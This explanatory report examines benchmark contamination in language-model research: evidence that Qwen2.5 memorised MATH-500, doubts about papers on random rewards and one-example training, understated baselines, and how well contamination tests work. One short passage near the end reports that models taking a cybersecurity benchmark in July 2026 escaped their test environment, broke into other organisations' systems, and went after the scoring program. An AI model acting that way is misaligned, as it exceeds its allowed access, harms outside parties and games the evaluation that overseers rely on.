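The audits could rarely establish whether a particular model had been trained on a particular test. In 2025, a group based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai found strong evidence that Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had been trained on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Researchers had already used the two together in a series of surprising papers on how language models learn to reason, several of which later passed review at leading conferences.

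### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task and rewarding the better attempts. In mathematics, a simple program can give a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It requires correct answers but no worked solutions.

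A common algorithm for this, GRPO, compares a model's answers with each other. Suppose the model attempts one problem 16 times and gets four right, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO makes the tokens in the four correct answers more probable and those in the other twelve less probable. Once a token's probability has moved by a set amount, for example 20%, GRPO stops pushing it further in that direction. This limit, called clipping, plays a part in the dispute over random rewards.

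### One example, no answers, random rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen2.5-Math model on a single problem. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained a model without correct answers by rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Its score rose from 50.6% to 84.2% on MATH-500 and from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems. The method can train a model on the test questions without their answers. The researchers disclose this, but a score obtained that way measures performance on questions the model has practised on.

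Other groups rewarded models for being confident. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training a Qwen model to make its most likely outputs even more likely. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, report that training with a similar signal matched ordinary GRPO on mathematical benchmarks.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Rewarding only wrong answers also helped, raising the score by 21.2 points in early figures that co-author Nathan Lambert gave in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Random and incorrect rewards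 often did nothing for models from other families, such as Meta's Llama.

If random rewards can produce most of the gain, a gain on Qwen2.5 is weak evidence that a new method teaches reasoning. Shao and colleagues' result was therefore a warning about other studies' results, and they did not recommend random rewards as a training method.

### Finishing the question from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had memorised the MATH-500 problems. To test this, they gave a model the first part of a problem, let it continue, and checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly and whether its continuation contained the correct answer.

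One MATH-500 problem asks for how many positive integers *n* > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question as it appears in the benchmark and then gave the right answer, 7. Given the same words, Llama3.1-8B generated a different question, about divisors.

The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word from the first 60%:

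| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama's results give a rough idea of how often a model can guess the rest of a problem. Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Llama completed 17.8% of them exactly, so a high rate at that length would be weak evidence of memorisation. Given only the first 40%, Llama completed 0.6% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2%, which is too many to explain by guessing.

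The two AIME rows are a useful comparison because they come from the same competition a year apart, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 between the two contests. The mathematical version reproduced six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the result on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark on which Qwen's completion rate was zero.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading only the first 60% of each one, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. The answer rate is less conclusive than the completion rate, since a model that recalls the whole question can then solve it by working it out. Wu and colleagues think the training text probably also included solutions, because websites such as GitHub store benchmark problems with their official solutions and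 Qwen's continuations contained coherent reasoning that led to the right answer.

This is strong evidence of contamination, much stronger than the comparison of dates behind most "likely" labels in the security audit. In the earlier formula, *c*(*m* − *a*), it suggests that *c*, the share of test items seen in training, is at least about half for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The size of the inflation is still unknown, because the evidence doesn't show how much better the model does on those items than it would have done without seeing them. It also doesn't show that Alibaba included the benchmark on purpose.

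Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more models in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They found no sign of memorisation in Llama or in OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, but the newer Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### A control with newly generated arithmetic

If random rewards work by bringing out memorised answers, they should fail on problems the model cannot have memorised. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes formed from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five-step problems and, separately, on ten-step problems, each time using 700 problems for training and 300 for checking progress.

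Many of the answers have long decimals, which a model will almost never get exactly right. A reward of 1 or 0 would therefore have been 0 nearly every time, and the model would have learned nothing. The researchers used a graded reward instead. For a model's answer *a* and a correct answer *b*, it is approximately

*r* = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

If the correct answer is 8,586, a model that answers 8,586.5 gets about 0.75. One that answers 8,600 gets about 0.50, because it is far off in absolute terms but close in relative terms.

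With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended with a higher score than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced marginal gains on the five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the model learning the answer format. These gains faded on the ten-step problems. When they inverted the rewards, so that better answers earned less, performance collapsed.

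Wu and colleagues write that these results "rule out" the idea that random rewards work simply because Qwen2.5 is good at mathematics. This claim is too strong, because the control changes more than whether the model has seen the problems. Long arithmetic has no wording to interpret, the reward is graded, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for multiplying fractions. New competition problems of about the same difficulty would be a closer control.

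LiveMathBench comes nearer to that. Yan and colleagues found that models trained with spurious rewards improved only marginally on it. The models improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that they learned to present their answers better. With 100 questions, though, a real gain of a few points would be hard to distinguish from noise.

### What random rewards might be amplifying

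Both sides agree on how a random reward can change a model in a consistent direction. Random rewards raise each token's probability about as often as they lower it. Clipping blocks updates that would move the probability more than 20% from its old value, but allows corrections that bring it back. A token with a probability of 0.5 can fall below 0.4 or rise above 0.6, so the upward and downward corrections roughly cancel out. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1, so it is only ever corrected upward. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to write what it already tends to write.

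They disagree about what Qwen2.5 tends to write. Wu and colleagues think it writes memorised answers but, before reinforcement learning, often fails to present them in the expected format. In their view, the score jumps once training has fixed the format.

Shao and colleagues point instead to a habit of reasoning in code. Qwen2.5-Math models often write a short Python-style program while solving a problem, without running it. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with random rewards, and accuracy rose too. Lambert reports in Interconnects that the team also repeated the training without clipping, and that the results supported their account of how clipping makes the habit more common.

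In *Mirage or Method?*, a different group (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general condition, which is whether the model can already solve a task within several tries before reinforcement learning. When it can, training on one example or with inaccurate rewards often seems to work. On harder tasks, these methods produce little learning, while ordinary reinforcement learning still works.

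The explanations make different predictions about what random rewards should do elsewhere:

| What random rewards amplify | On new problems | On another model family |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Little gain beyond better formatting | A gain only if that family memorised the benchmark too |
| A habit of reasoning in code | A gain if writing code helps with those problems | A gain only if the family has a useful habit of its own |
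| Abilities that already match the task | A gain if the untrained model often succeeds within a few tries | A gain on tasks that the family is already good at |

The failure of random rewards on Llama and OLMo fits the explanations in all three rows, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The marginal gains on LiveMathBench fit memorisation best.

The MinervaMath results don't fit that explanation well. Yan and colleagues studied contamination using MinervaMath and MATH-500 because scores on these two benchmarks changed most under spurious rewards. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MinervaMath problem, it reproduced the rest for only 0.4% of them. Either the model had learned from these problems without being able to recite them, or random rewards can produce large gains without contamination.

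Two other papers support the second possibility. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical model of why spurious rewards could help even on uncontaminated benchmarks. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports substantial gains from training on one unlabelled example in a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. That method rewards confidence rather than assigning rewards at random, but it also works by making probable tokens more probable.

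Yan and colleagues looked inside the model for more direct evidence. As training with spurious rewards went on, Qwen2.5-Math became better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500 problems and worse at predicting the full text. Llama got worse at both. Yan and colleagues also found internal units that they could turn up or down to strengthen or weaken the effect, as one would expect from a shortcut to stored answers. However, they classified questions as leaked if the model answered them incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

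The explanations can all be true. A model will often solve problems from a memorised benchmark within a few tries, and memorised solutions may contain code. Qwen stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in benchmark questions, so Lambert suspected a milder kind of contamination, in which Qwen had trained on MATH problems with different numbers. He added that nobody could be sure without the training data.

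It is well established that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500. Memorisation is plausibly the main reason random rewards work, but that question is still open. The memorisation itself is enough reason for a reviewer of a new training method to question a higher MATH-500 score from Qwen2.5, because the score alone doesn't show whether the model's recall, formatting or reasoning improved.

### Untrained models that scored too low

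The papers' main result is usually a gain, meaning the score after training minus the score before. Even on a clean benchmark, the gain looks bigger than it is if researchers test the untrained model in a way that understates its score.

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that seven popular papers, including those on random rewards and on one training example, gave for models before training with scores for the same models reported by Alibaba or obtained from standardised tests. In most papers, the starting score was too low. In quite a few, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly tested. Better prompts, a few worked examples or a more forgiving program for reading the answers might have produced the same improvement without training.

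The paper on random rewards reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training, while other groups measured about 64%. Measured from 64%, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21 percentage points to about 6, and the gain from correct rewards from 29 to about 14.

These smaller figures are rough, because they come from subtracting scores measured with different test procedures. A better procedure might also have raised the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, so their criticism shows that the gains were uncertain, not that they were zero. They asked researchers to release the trained models and the answers to each question so that others could check.

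Part of the problem is the chat template, a set of markers for the start and end of the user's message. Qwen's base models had not learned to use it, and Wu and colleagues found that adding the official template sharply lowered the models' scores on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the performance Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had without the template.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the random-reward study, similarly reports that an irrelevant piece of text in the prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, like those in the team's paper, the irrelevant text improved the result almost as much as training with random rewards did.

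In the conference abstract of their paper on training with one example, Wang and colleagues report that only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH-500 went beyond "format correction". The other 29 points, or 77% of the gain, came from the model learning to present its answers properly. Across six benchmarks, the average gain was 18.1 points, of which 7.0 were unrelated to format. An earlier abstract gave the same totals without this breakdown.

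In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied how much scores depend on the test procedure. (Prabhu co-wrote both this study and the criticism of the seven papers.) They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing. On small benchmarks, scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

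Other settings also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most probable next token, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points. Some papers reported a single run while others averaged as many as 64, and some let the model write ten times as much as others did.

When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, most of the gains from reinforcement learning were modest. For models already trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, the gains were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Reinforcement learning did more for Qwen2.5-Math, but the resulting models often still scored below Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions. Many of the trained models also did much worse on AIME 2025 than on the older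 problems, which is a sign of overfitting to familiar tests.

Random variation is a bigger problem for AIME than for MATH-500. With 500 questions, the margin of error for a single score is about four points, so chance can't explain a 21-point gain. A starting score that is 15 points too low explains much more of that gain.

### Where the papers were accepted

All the papers with surprising gains in this table passed peer review:

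| Paper | What the researchers rewarded or trained on | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Correct answers to one problem | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Zuo and colleagues | Agreement with the model's most common answer | NeurIPS 2025 |
| *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* | Confidence | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Confidence | ICLR 2026 |
| Shao and colleagues | Random and incorrect rewards, among others | ICML 2026 |
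| *One-shot Entropy Minimization* | Confidence on one unlabelled example | ICML 2026 |

Reviewers may have noticed the problem in a paper they accepted. A conference can reasonably accept a paper because its result is puzzling, and some of these papers include the checks that critics wanted.

The random-reward paper is the clearest example. Its June 2025 preprint already reported that the effect often failed to appear in Llama and OLMo. A February 2026 revision explained the role of clipping and warned that Qwen models can make large gains even from random rewards, without any improvement in ability. The ICML version, whose abstract doesn't mention contamination, recommends that researchers test several model families and include a run with spurious rewards as a control.

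In their poster, Wang and colleagues report similar results from one or a few examples for three more models. Two of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a small DeepSeek model, offer little independent support because the DeepSeek model was built from Qwen2.5-Math. The third, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, comes from another model family.

"One-shot Entropy Minimization" took the most expensive precaution by training its own model on decontaminated data. This directly answers the objection about Qwen's training data, but few academic groups could afford it.

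The researchers may have added a second model family or a corrected starting score because of a reviewer, public criticism or their own plans, and readers can't tell which from the additions alone. For instance, the one-example paper's breakdown by format also appears in a revised preprint, so its presence in the NeurIPS version can't be credited to the conference's reviewers. A revision made after submission would be better evidence of reviewers' influence if there were a review requesting it.

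The critical studies were published at the same conferences. AAAI published Wu and colleagues' paper on memorisation on 14 March 2026, *Mirage or Method?* appeared at ICLR 2026, and Yan and colleagues presented their work at ICML 2026. ICLR 2026 also accepted *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, which uses the code behind TTRL. In it, He and colleagues report that rewards based on a model's own judgement stop helping as training scales up but remain useful for small datasets. ICML reviewers could have known about the contamination evidence, which had been public since 2025.

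### Checks that a reviewer could have requested cheaply

The partial-prompt test was the most useful check for the effort involved. It needs the benchmark and the model's weights, which anyone could download, and no access to Alibaba's training data. Completing the last 40% of 500 short problems takes perhaps 50,000 tokens, which a single graphics processor can generate in minutes, so a reviewer could have run the test without the authors' help. A failure to reproduce the problems would not have ruled out contamination, but a rate of 54.6% would have changed how anyone read the results.

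Retesting the untrained model would add little computation to a project that has already generated many answers per problem during training. Authors could report its score with and without the chat template, and with and without a few worked examples. Testing all four combinations on MATH-500 would take 2,000 answers, or about 8 million tokens if every answer reached the 4,096-token limit that Wu and colleagues used. The results would fit in the response that NeurIPS allows authors to write to each review.

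Running a newer benchmark takes equally little compute, provided that the authors still have the trained model, but one that is large enough is hard to find. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks, which reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers. Averaging doesn't make 30 problems from AIME 2025 more representative of mathematics in general, so a reviewer should treat a small difference in scores with caution.

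Training a second model family or running a control with random rewards takes more work because the authors have to repeat the experiment, and either might take longer than the week of discussion with reviewers. For models of this size, though, authors with working code would mostly need to change the model's name or replace the reward with a coin toss. From the coin-toss run, a reviewer can see how much of the gain required any information about the correct answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained did not require this information.

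## Three contamination tests tried on 25 models

The partial-prompt test was informative about Qwen2.5 because the model could recite whole questions. A model can also benefit from questions it has seen but cannot recite, so a reviewer might ask for a more sensitive contamination test. Researchers have proposed many, but when one group tried three leading methods on models with known training data, only 60% of the results were correct.

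### What the main tests need

| Test | Sign of contamination | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The same runs of words in the benchmark and the training data | The training data |
| Membership inference | Unusually high confidence in the exact wording of an item | The model's token probabilities |
| Dataset inference | Higher confidence in the benchmark than in similar unseen text | Token probabilities and a comparable set known to be unseen |
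| Original against altered items | Better performance on the original wording than on rewritten copies | Only the model's outputs, though token probabilities help |

Text overlap gives the most direct evidence, but usually only the developer can search the training data. A search for exact copies can also miss reworded items. It can miss fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic training data based on the questions too, as Song, Yan and colleagues point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026).

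Membership inference tests whether a language model trained on a text by examining the probabilities it gives to the text's tokens, which tend to be higher if it did. But any model gives high probabilities to common phrases, so a high probability for one item proves little. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can establish the test's false-alarm rate, because that would require copies of the model that had not trained on the item, and retraining a large model is too expensive. They consider a model's recitation of the text sounder evidence. They also accept tests on "canaries", special strings that data owners plant in a text before publishing it, but these tests can't help with a benchmark that is already public.

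Comparing original items with altered copies avoids the need for unseen text. In *SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites a programming problem, changing the function names, variable names and test cases but not what the code does. If the original is easier for the tested model than every rewritten copy, the method labels the problem as leaked. The tester can measure this directly from token probabilities. If only outputs are available, the tester gives the model the beginning of each version and measures how closely its continuation matches the real one.

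To evaluate the method, Li and colleagues trained models further on half of a dataset. After Qwen2.5-7B had trained on that half once, the method scored 75 with token probabilities and 53 with outputs alone, where random guessing would score about 50. After five passes, the outputs-only score was 82. These figures may be too favourable because the researchers had first removed every problem whose original version was already the easiest. They did this in case the models already knew those problems, but it also removed clean problems that would have caused false alarms.

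Song and colleagues tried a cruder comparison on 100 multiple-choice questions. Copies of a model deleted parts of each question, rewrote the rest and added irrelevant text, and another copy answered using the combined versions. Several models did better this way than when the questions were passed on unchanged. The researchers attribute this to fragments triggering memories of the benchmark. But several rewritten versions might also explain a question better than one, and with 100 questions a gain of a few points could be due to chance.

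### The three methods

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, chose 25 models whose training data they could establish. Four were from the Pythia family and three from OLMo 2, both open research projects. Seven were medical models and 11 Polish-language models.

LLM Dataset Inference pools weak signals from many texts:

1. The tester takes a suspect set, such as a benchmark's training split, and a comparison set of similar texts that the model has not seen.
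2. A program calculates several measures for each text, such as how probable the model finds its least expected tokens.
3. Using some texts from both sets, a simple classifier learns to combine the measures into one score.
4. On the remaining texts, the tester checks whether the suspect set scores higher than chance would explain. The researchers used a threshold of *p* < 0.1, so even under ideal conditions about one clean set in ten would cause a false alarm.

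Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no unseen comparison set exists. The tester trains a small language model on some of the suspect texts and uses it to generate artificial endings for others. One classifier then separates real from artificial endings by their text alone, while another also uses the audited model's probability measures. If these measures improve the classification, the tester concludes that the audited model was trained on the real texts.

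CoDeC compares a model's confidence on each item alone with its confidence when the item follows another from the same dataset. The added example usually helps if the dataset is unfamiliar, because it shows the format and vocabulary, but it adds little and can even interfere if the dataset is familiar. The contamination score is the share of items for which the example lowers the model's confidence. A score above 0.8 counts as contaminated, one below 0.6 as clean, and anything between as inconclusive.

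### Where the methods failed

The table adds up the published counts of correct results, treating inconclusive ones as wrong:

| Models | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical | 18 of 28 | – | 11 of 28 |
| Polish | 47 of 66 | – | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 (73%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 71 of 144 (49%) |

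Overall, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. That share depends on the mix of cases, so it is not a general accuracy rate for contamination tests. For instance, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 13 of 15 cases on OLMo 2 mainly because 14 of its verdicts were "not trained on" and most of the datasets were unseen.

LLM Dataset Inference did well on Pythia, where the comparison texts came from the same sources as the suspect texts. In all four models, it raised no false alarms and missed only the web text from Common Crawl.

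The comparison sets were less suitable for OLMo 2. The developers had trained these models on the training split of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. LLM Dataset Inference flagged all three training splits in all three models, so six of its nine alarms were false. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the false alarms came from differences in style or difficulty between a benchmark's training and test questions. Always answering "clean" would have been right in 15 of the 18 cases, compared with 12 for the method.

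All seven medical models had trained on the training splits of two medical benchmarks, but the method detected only four of these 14 cases. It also often missed the datasets used to teach the Polish models to follow instructions. It flagged a different dataset in all five base models, though none of them had trained on it.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed on Pythia because the method had too little text to work with. With 2,000 documents per dataset, about the size of a benchmark, the small language model wrote such poor endings that a classifier could usually recognise them without any information about Pythia. On Hacker News posts, the method missed the training data in all four models and wrongly flagged the unseen data in all four. When the researchers used endings from a generator trained on nearly the full data, all eight of these results were correct, and the number of correct results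 across the four datasets rose from 12 to 23 of 32. A benchmark's makers cannot supply that much extra text.

CoDeC could broadly distinguish sources used in training from unrelated benchmarks, but it was too coarse to distinguish one part of a dataset from another. On Pythia, it flagged every dataset in the study, whether or not the model had trained on the part being tested. This matters because developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's official training split. OLMo 2's developers trained on GSM8K's training split and kept the test split separate, yet CoDeC flagged the test split in two of the three models and was inconclusive for the other. A reviewer who relied on it would have rejected a valid score.

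The researchers ran the methods mostly with default settings on models of up to 27 billion parameters, so better tuning might improve the results. They also applied two of the methods to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta with undisclosed training data. LLM Dataset Inference flagged GSM8K's training split for every model family except Google's Gemma 3, and the researchers infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that data. This is weak evidence, because the same method often missed known training data in the medical models.

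### How small a leak a test can find

A clean result means little unless the test had a good chance of finding a leak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive a rough formula for the smallest share of leaked items, *c*, that a test has an 80% chance of detecting with a 5% false-alarm rate:

*c* ≈ 2.49 / (*e*√*n*)

Here *n* is the number of items in the benchmark, and *e* is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. The formula assumes a large set of clean items for comparison. If the gap is half a standard deviation, a tester with 500 questions could reliably detect a leak of about 22% or more of them. With the 30 problems of an AIME contest, about 91% would have to leak before the tester could reliably detect it.

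Even these figures may be optimistic. In nine experiments with small samples, the formula gave an 80% chance of detection, but the measured chance was between 1% and 74%.

The gap also depends on how the items leaked. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on benchmark questions, with four copies of each. The gap was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with shuffled words. When they trained it only on the answers, the gap was indistinguishable from zero.

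### BenchChecker and the history of bug fixes

Some tests do better by using evidence from outside the model. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks that require a model to fix real bugs in public software projects. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 bugs to fix. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it because of contamination concerns.

BenchChecker first tests whether a model has trained on a project's code. It finds rare words that occur repeatedly in the project and are hard to guess from context, gives the model the code leading up to each one, and counts how often the model produces the exact word. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed 10% of the time, it would have only about a 0.2% chance of 20 or more successes in 100 independent attempts. The program then searches the project's public history and flags a bug if its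 fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff.

The researchers measured the method's performance by AUC, as in the civil war papers. Here, AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen contaminated item higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It describes only the ranking of items. To decide which items to flag, a reviewer also has to choose a cut-off score, which determines the detection rate (the share of contaminated items flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean items flagged).

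BenchChecker's AUC was around 0.9 across six benchmarks on three open models with known training data, while standard membership-inference measures mostly stayed near 0.5, or chance. On StarCoder2, one of the three models, BenchChecker flagged 98% of the contaminated bugs in SWE-bench Verified and 9% of the clean ones.

Wu, He and colleagues then removed the flagged bugs from leaderboard results published up to October 2025. For bugs that take a programmer one to four hours, the success rates of the ten best systems fell by 20–29% in relative terms. The leading system, TRAE, went from 19 of 42 bugs (45%) to 9 of 25 (36%). With only 25 bugs, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. The agreement among the ten systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same bugs and seven used models from the same family.

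Across all difficulty levels, the relative drop was at most 11.8%, and part of it is unrelated to memorisation. TRAE solved 78.8% of all 500 bugs and 74.7% of the 174 unflagged ones. But the unflagged bugs were harder on average, with 14% in the one-to-four-hour group compared with 8% of the full set. If TRAE had kept its original success rate at each difficulty level, its overall rate would still have fallen to 76.3%, so the change in difficulty explains more than half of its drop.

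The unflagged bugs may also differ in other ways, since many are in code that programmers later rewrote. The relative drop shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 5.2% for the best system of 2025. This suggests newer models rely less on remembered fixes, though a system that solves most bugs has less room for a large drop.

For closed models, BenchChecker's flags are mainly evidence of exposure. The first step found that every closed model had trained on all the projects in the two leaderboard benchmarks, so the flags depended on the public history and the training cutoff. If a company had not published a cutoff, the researchers assumed it was three months before release. Most other benchmarks have no comparable public history to search.

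### An audit that needs only the model's outputs

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind CoDeC to models that return only text. Dubiński and Cygert also worked on this study. The tester asks a model for the next token of a document, with and without similar documents placed before the text, and records whether the added documents correct a wrong prediction or spoil a right one. Predictions change at only about a tenth of positions, so the method selects 16 promising positions in each document. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests, which would cost about $13 at 500 tokens per request and $8 per million tokens.

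On 11 open models, the method had an average AUC of 0.952 for distinguishing datasets used in training from unseen ones. Three earlier outputs-only methods scored between 0.562 and 0.732. But the unseen datasets came from after the models' training cutoffs, so they may also have differed in style. The researchers did not use training and test splits of the same dataset, because these share too much wording. The high AUC therefore doesn't show that the method can solve the problem that CoDeC could not.

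The results on commercial models were much weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, so the audit was unreliable for them. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the audit did not clearly separate likely training data from material dated 2026. MMLU, which has been public for years, scored no higher than the newer material on any of the five models. Lau and colleagues explain that when a model already predicts a text almost perfectly, extra context can change few of its predictions. Their method may therefore become less sensitive as models improve. They also say that outputs alone cannot prove that a developer used particular data.

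### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 30% of the benchmark scores that reach a conference are contaminated, and that a test detects half of these and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. These rates are assumptions for the example. Out of 1,000 scores, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Uncontaminated | 35 | 665 | 700 |
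| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

Of the 815 scores with a clean result, 150 are contaminated, so a score that tests clean still has an 18% chance of being contaminated. A flag raises the chance from 30% to 81%, which would justify asking the authors for more evidence but not accusing them.

With the detection rate from the medical models (four of 14), a clean result would leave a 24% chance of contamination. If a badly matched comparison set raised the false-alarm rate to 50%, a flag would leave the chance at its starting value of 30%.

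Requiring papers to pass a contamination test would also give authors a reason to choose a weak test. A conference could instead require them to report how large a leak must be for their test to detect it. To measure that, they would need some items that the model has certainly seen and similar items that it has not, but outsiders generally don't have these for a closed model.

### What could replace testing

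Developers could report the overlap between their training data and public benchmarks, which only they can measure directly. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that, of 30 models, four had openly licensed training data and another five had developers who had published overlap statistics and their method.

More recent documents are not much better. In 2026, Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Only 5% fully stated what the evaluators had done about test items in the training data, and another 16% mentioned the issue but gave too little detail. The main objection to such reports is that outsiders cannot verify them. Even an honest report of zero overlap may only mean that a search for exact copies found none.

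Private test sets keep questions off the public web. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on a non-public imitation of GSM8K than on GSM8K itself. But other researchers cannot check private questions for mistakes, and whoever runs the test must either obtain the model's weights or send the questions to its developer. Having a trusted organisation do all the testing adds cost and delay, especially for small groups.

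Secrecy may not be enough for AI agents either. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said the breach had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the target was the scoring program.

Questions written after a model's training cutoff are a more convincing safeguard, but they take work to produce. Developers may also collect them for training soon after publication, so researchers have to keep replacing them, which makes it hard to compare scores from different years. In programming, a recent date can also mislead, because new projects often contain old code. This reuse caused 90% of the false alarms in the first step of BenchChecker.

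Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model processes a question, it stores intermediate numbers that it uses to write the answer. Benchmark makers would publish these numbers and the correct answers, but not the text of the questions. Normal training requires the text, so developers could not simply add the files to their training data. Other researchers would translate the numbers into the internal format of the model they wanted to test.

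The proposal relies on experiments with related techniques, and nobody has yet shown that the translation would preserve benchmark scores. Attackers can already reconstruct text from the stored numbers of some older model designs. A model that can answer a question from these numbers may also be able to write the question out on request. The scheme does not suit long conversations or most agent tasks. Testers would also need to load the numbers directly into companies' closed models, which today's text-based services do not allow.

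## Planted errors and AI reviewers: how much a reading finds

Zarzecki and colleagues knew which data their 25 models had trained on, so they could measure how often contamination tests fail. Measuring peer review the same way requires knowing which errors a paper contains, so researchers plant errors in a manuscript, send it to reviewers and count how many the reviewers report.

### What medical reviewers found

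In 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. The researchers tested whether reviewers find more when they don't know the authors' names or when they have to sign their reports, and found that neither made any difference.

A larger trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal, used three papers with nine major and five minor errors in each. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review.

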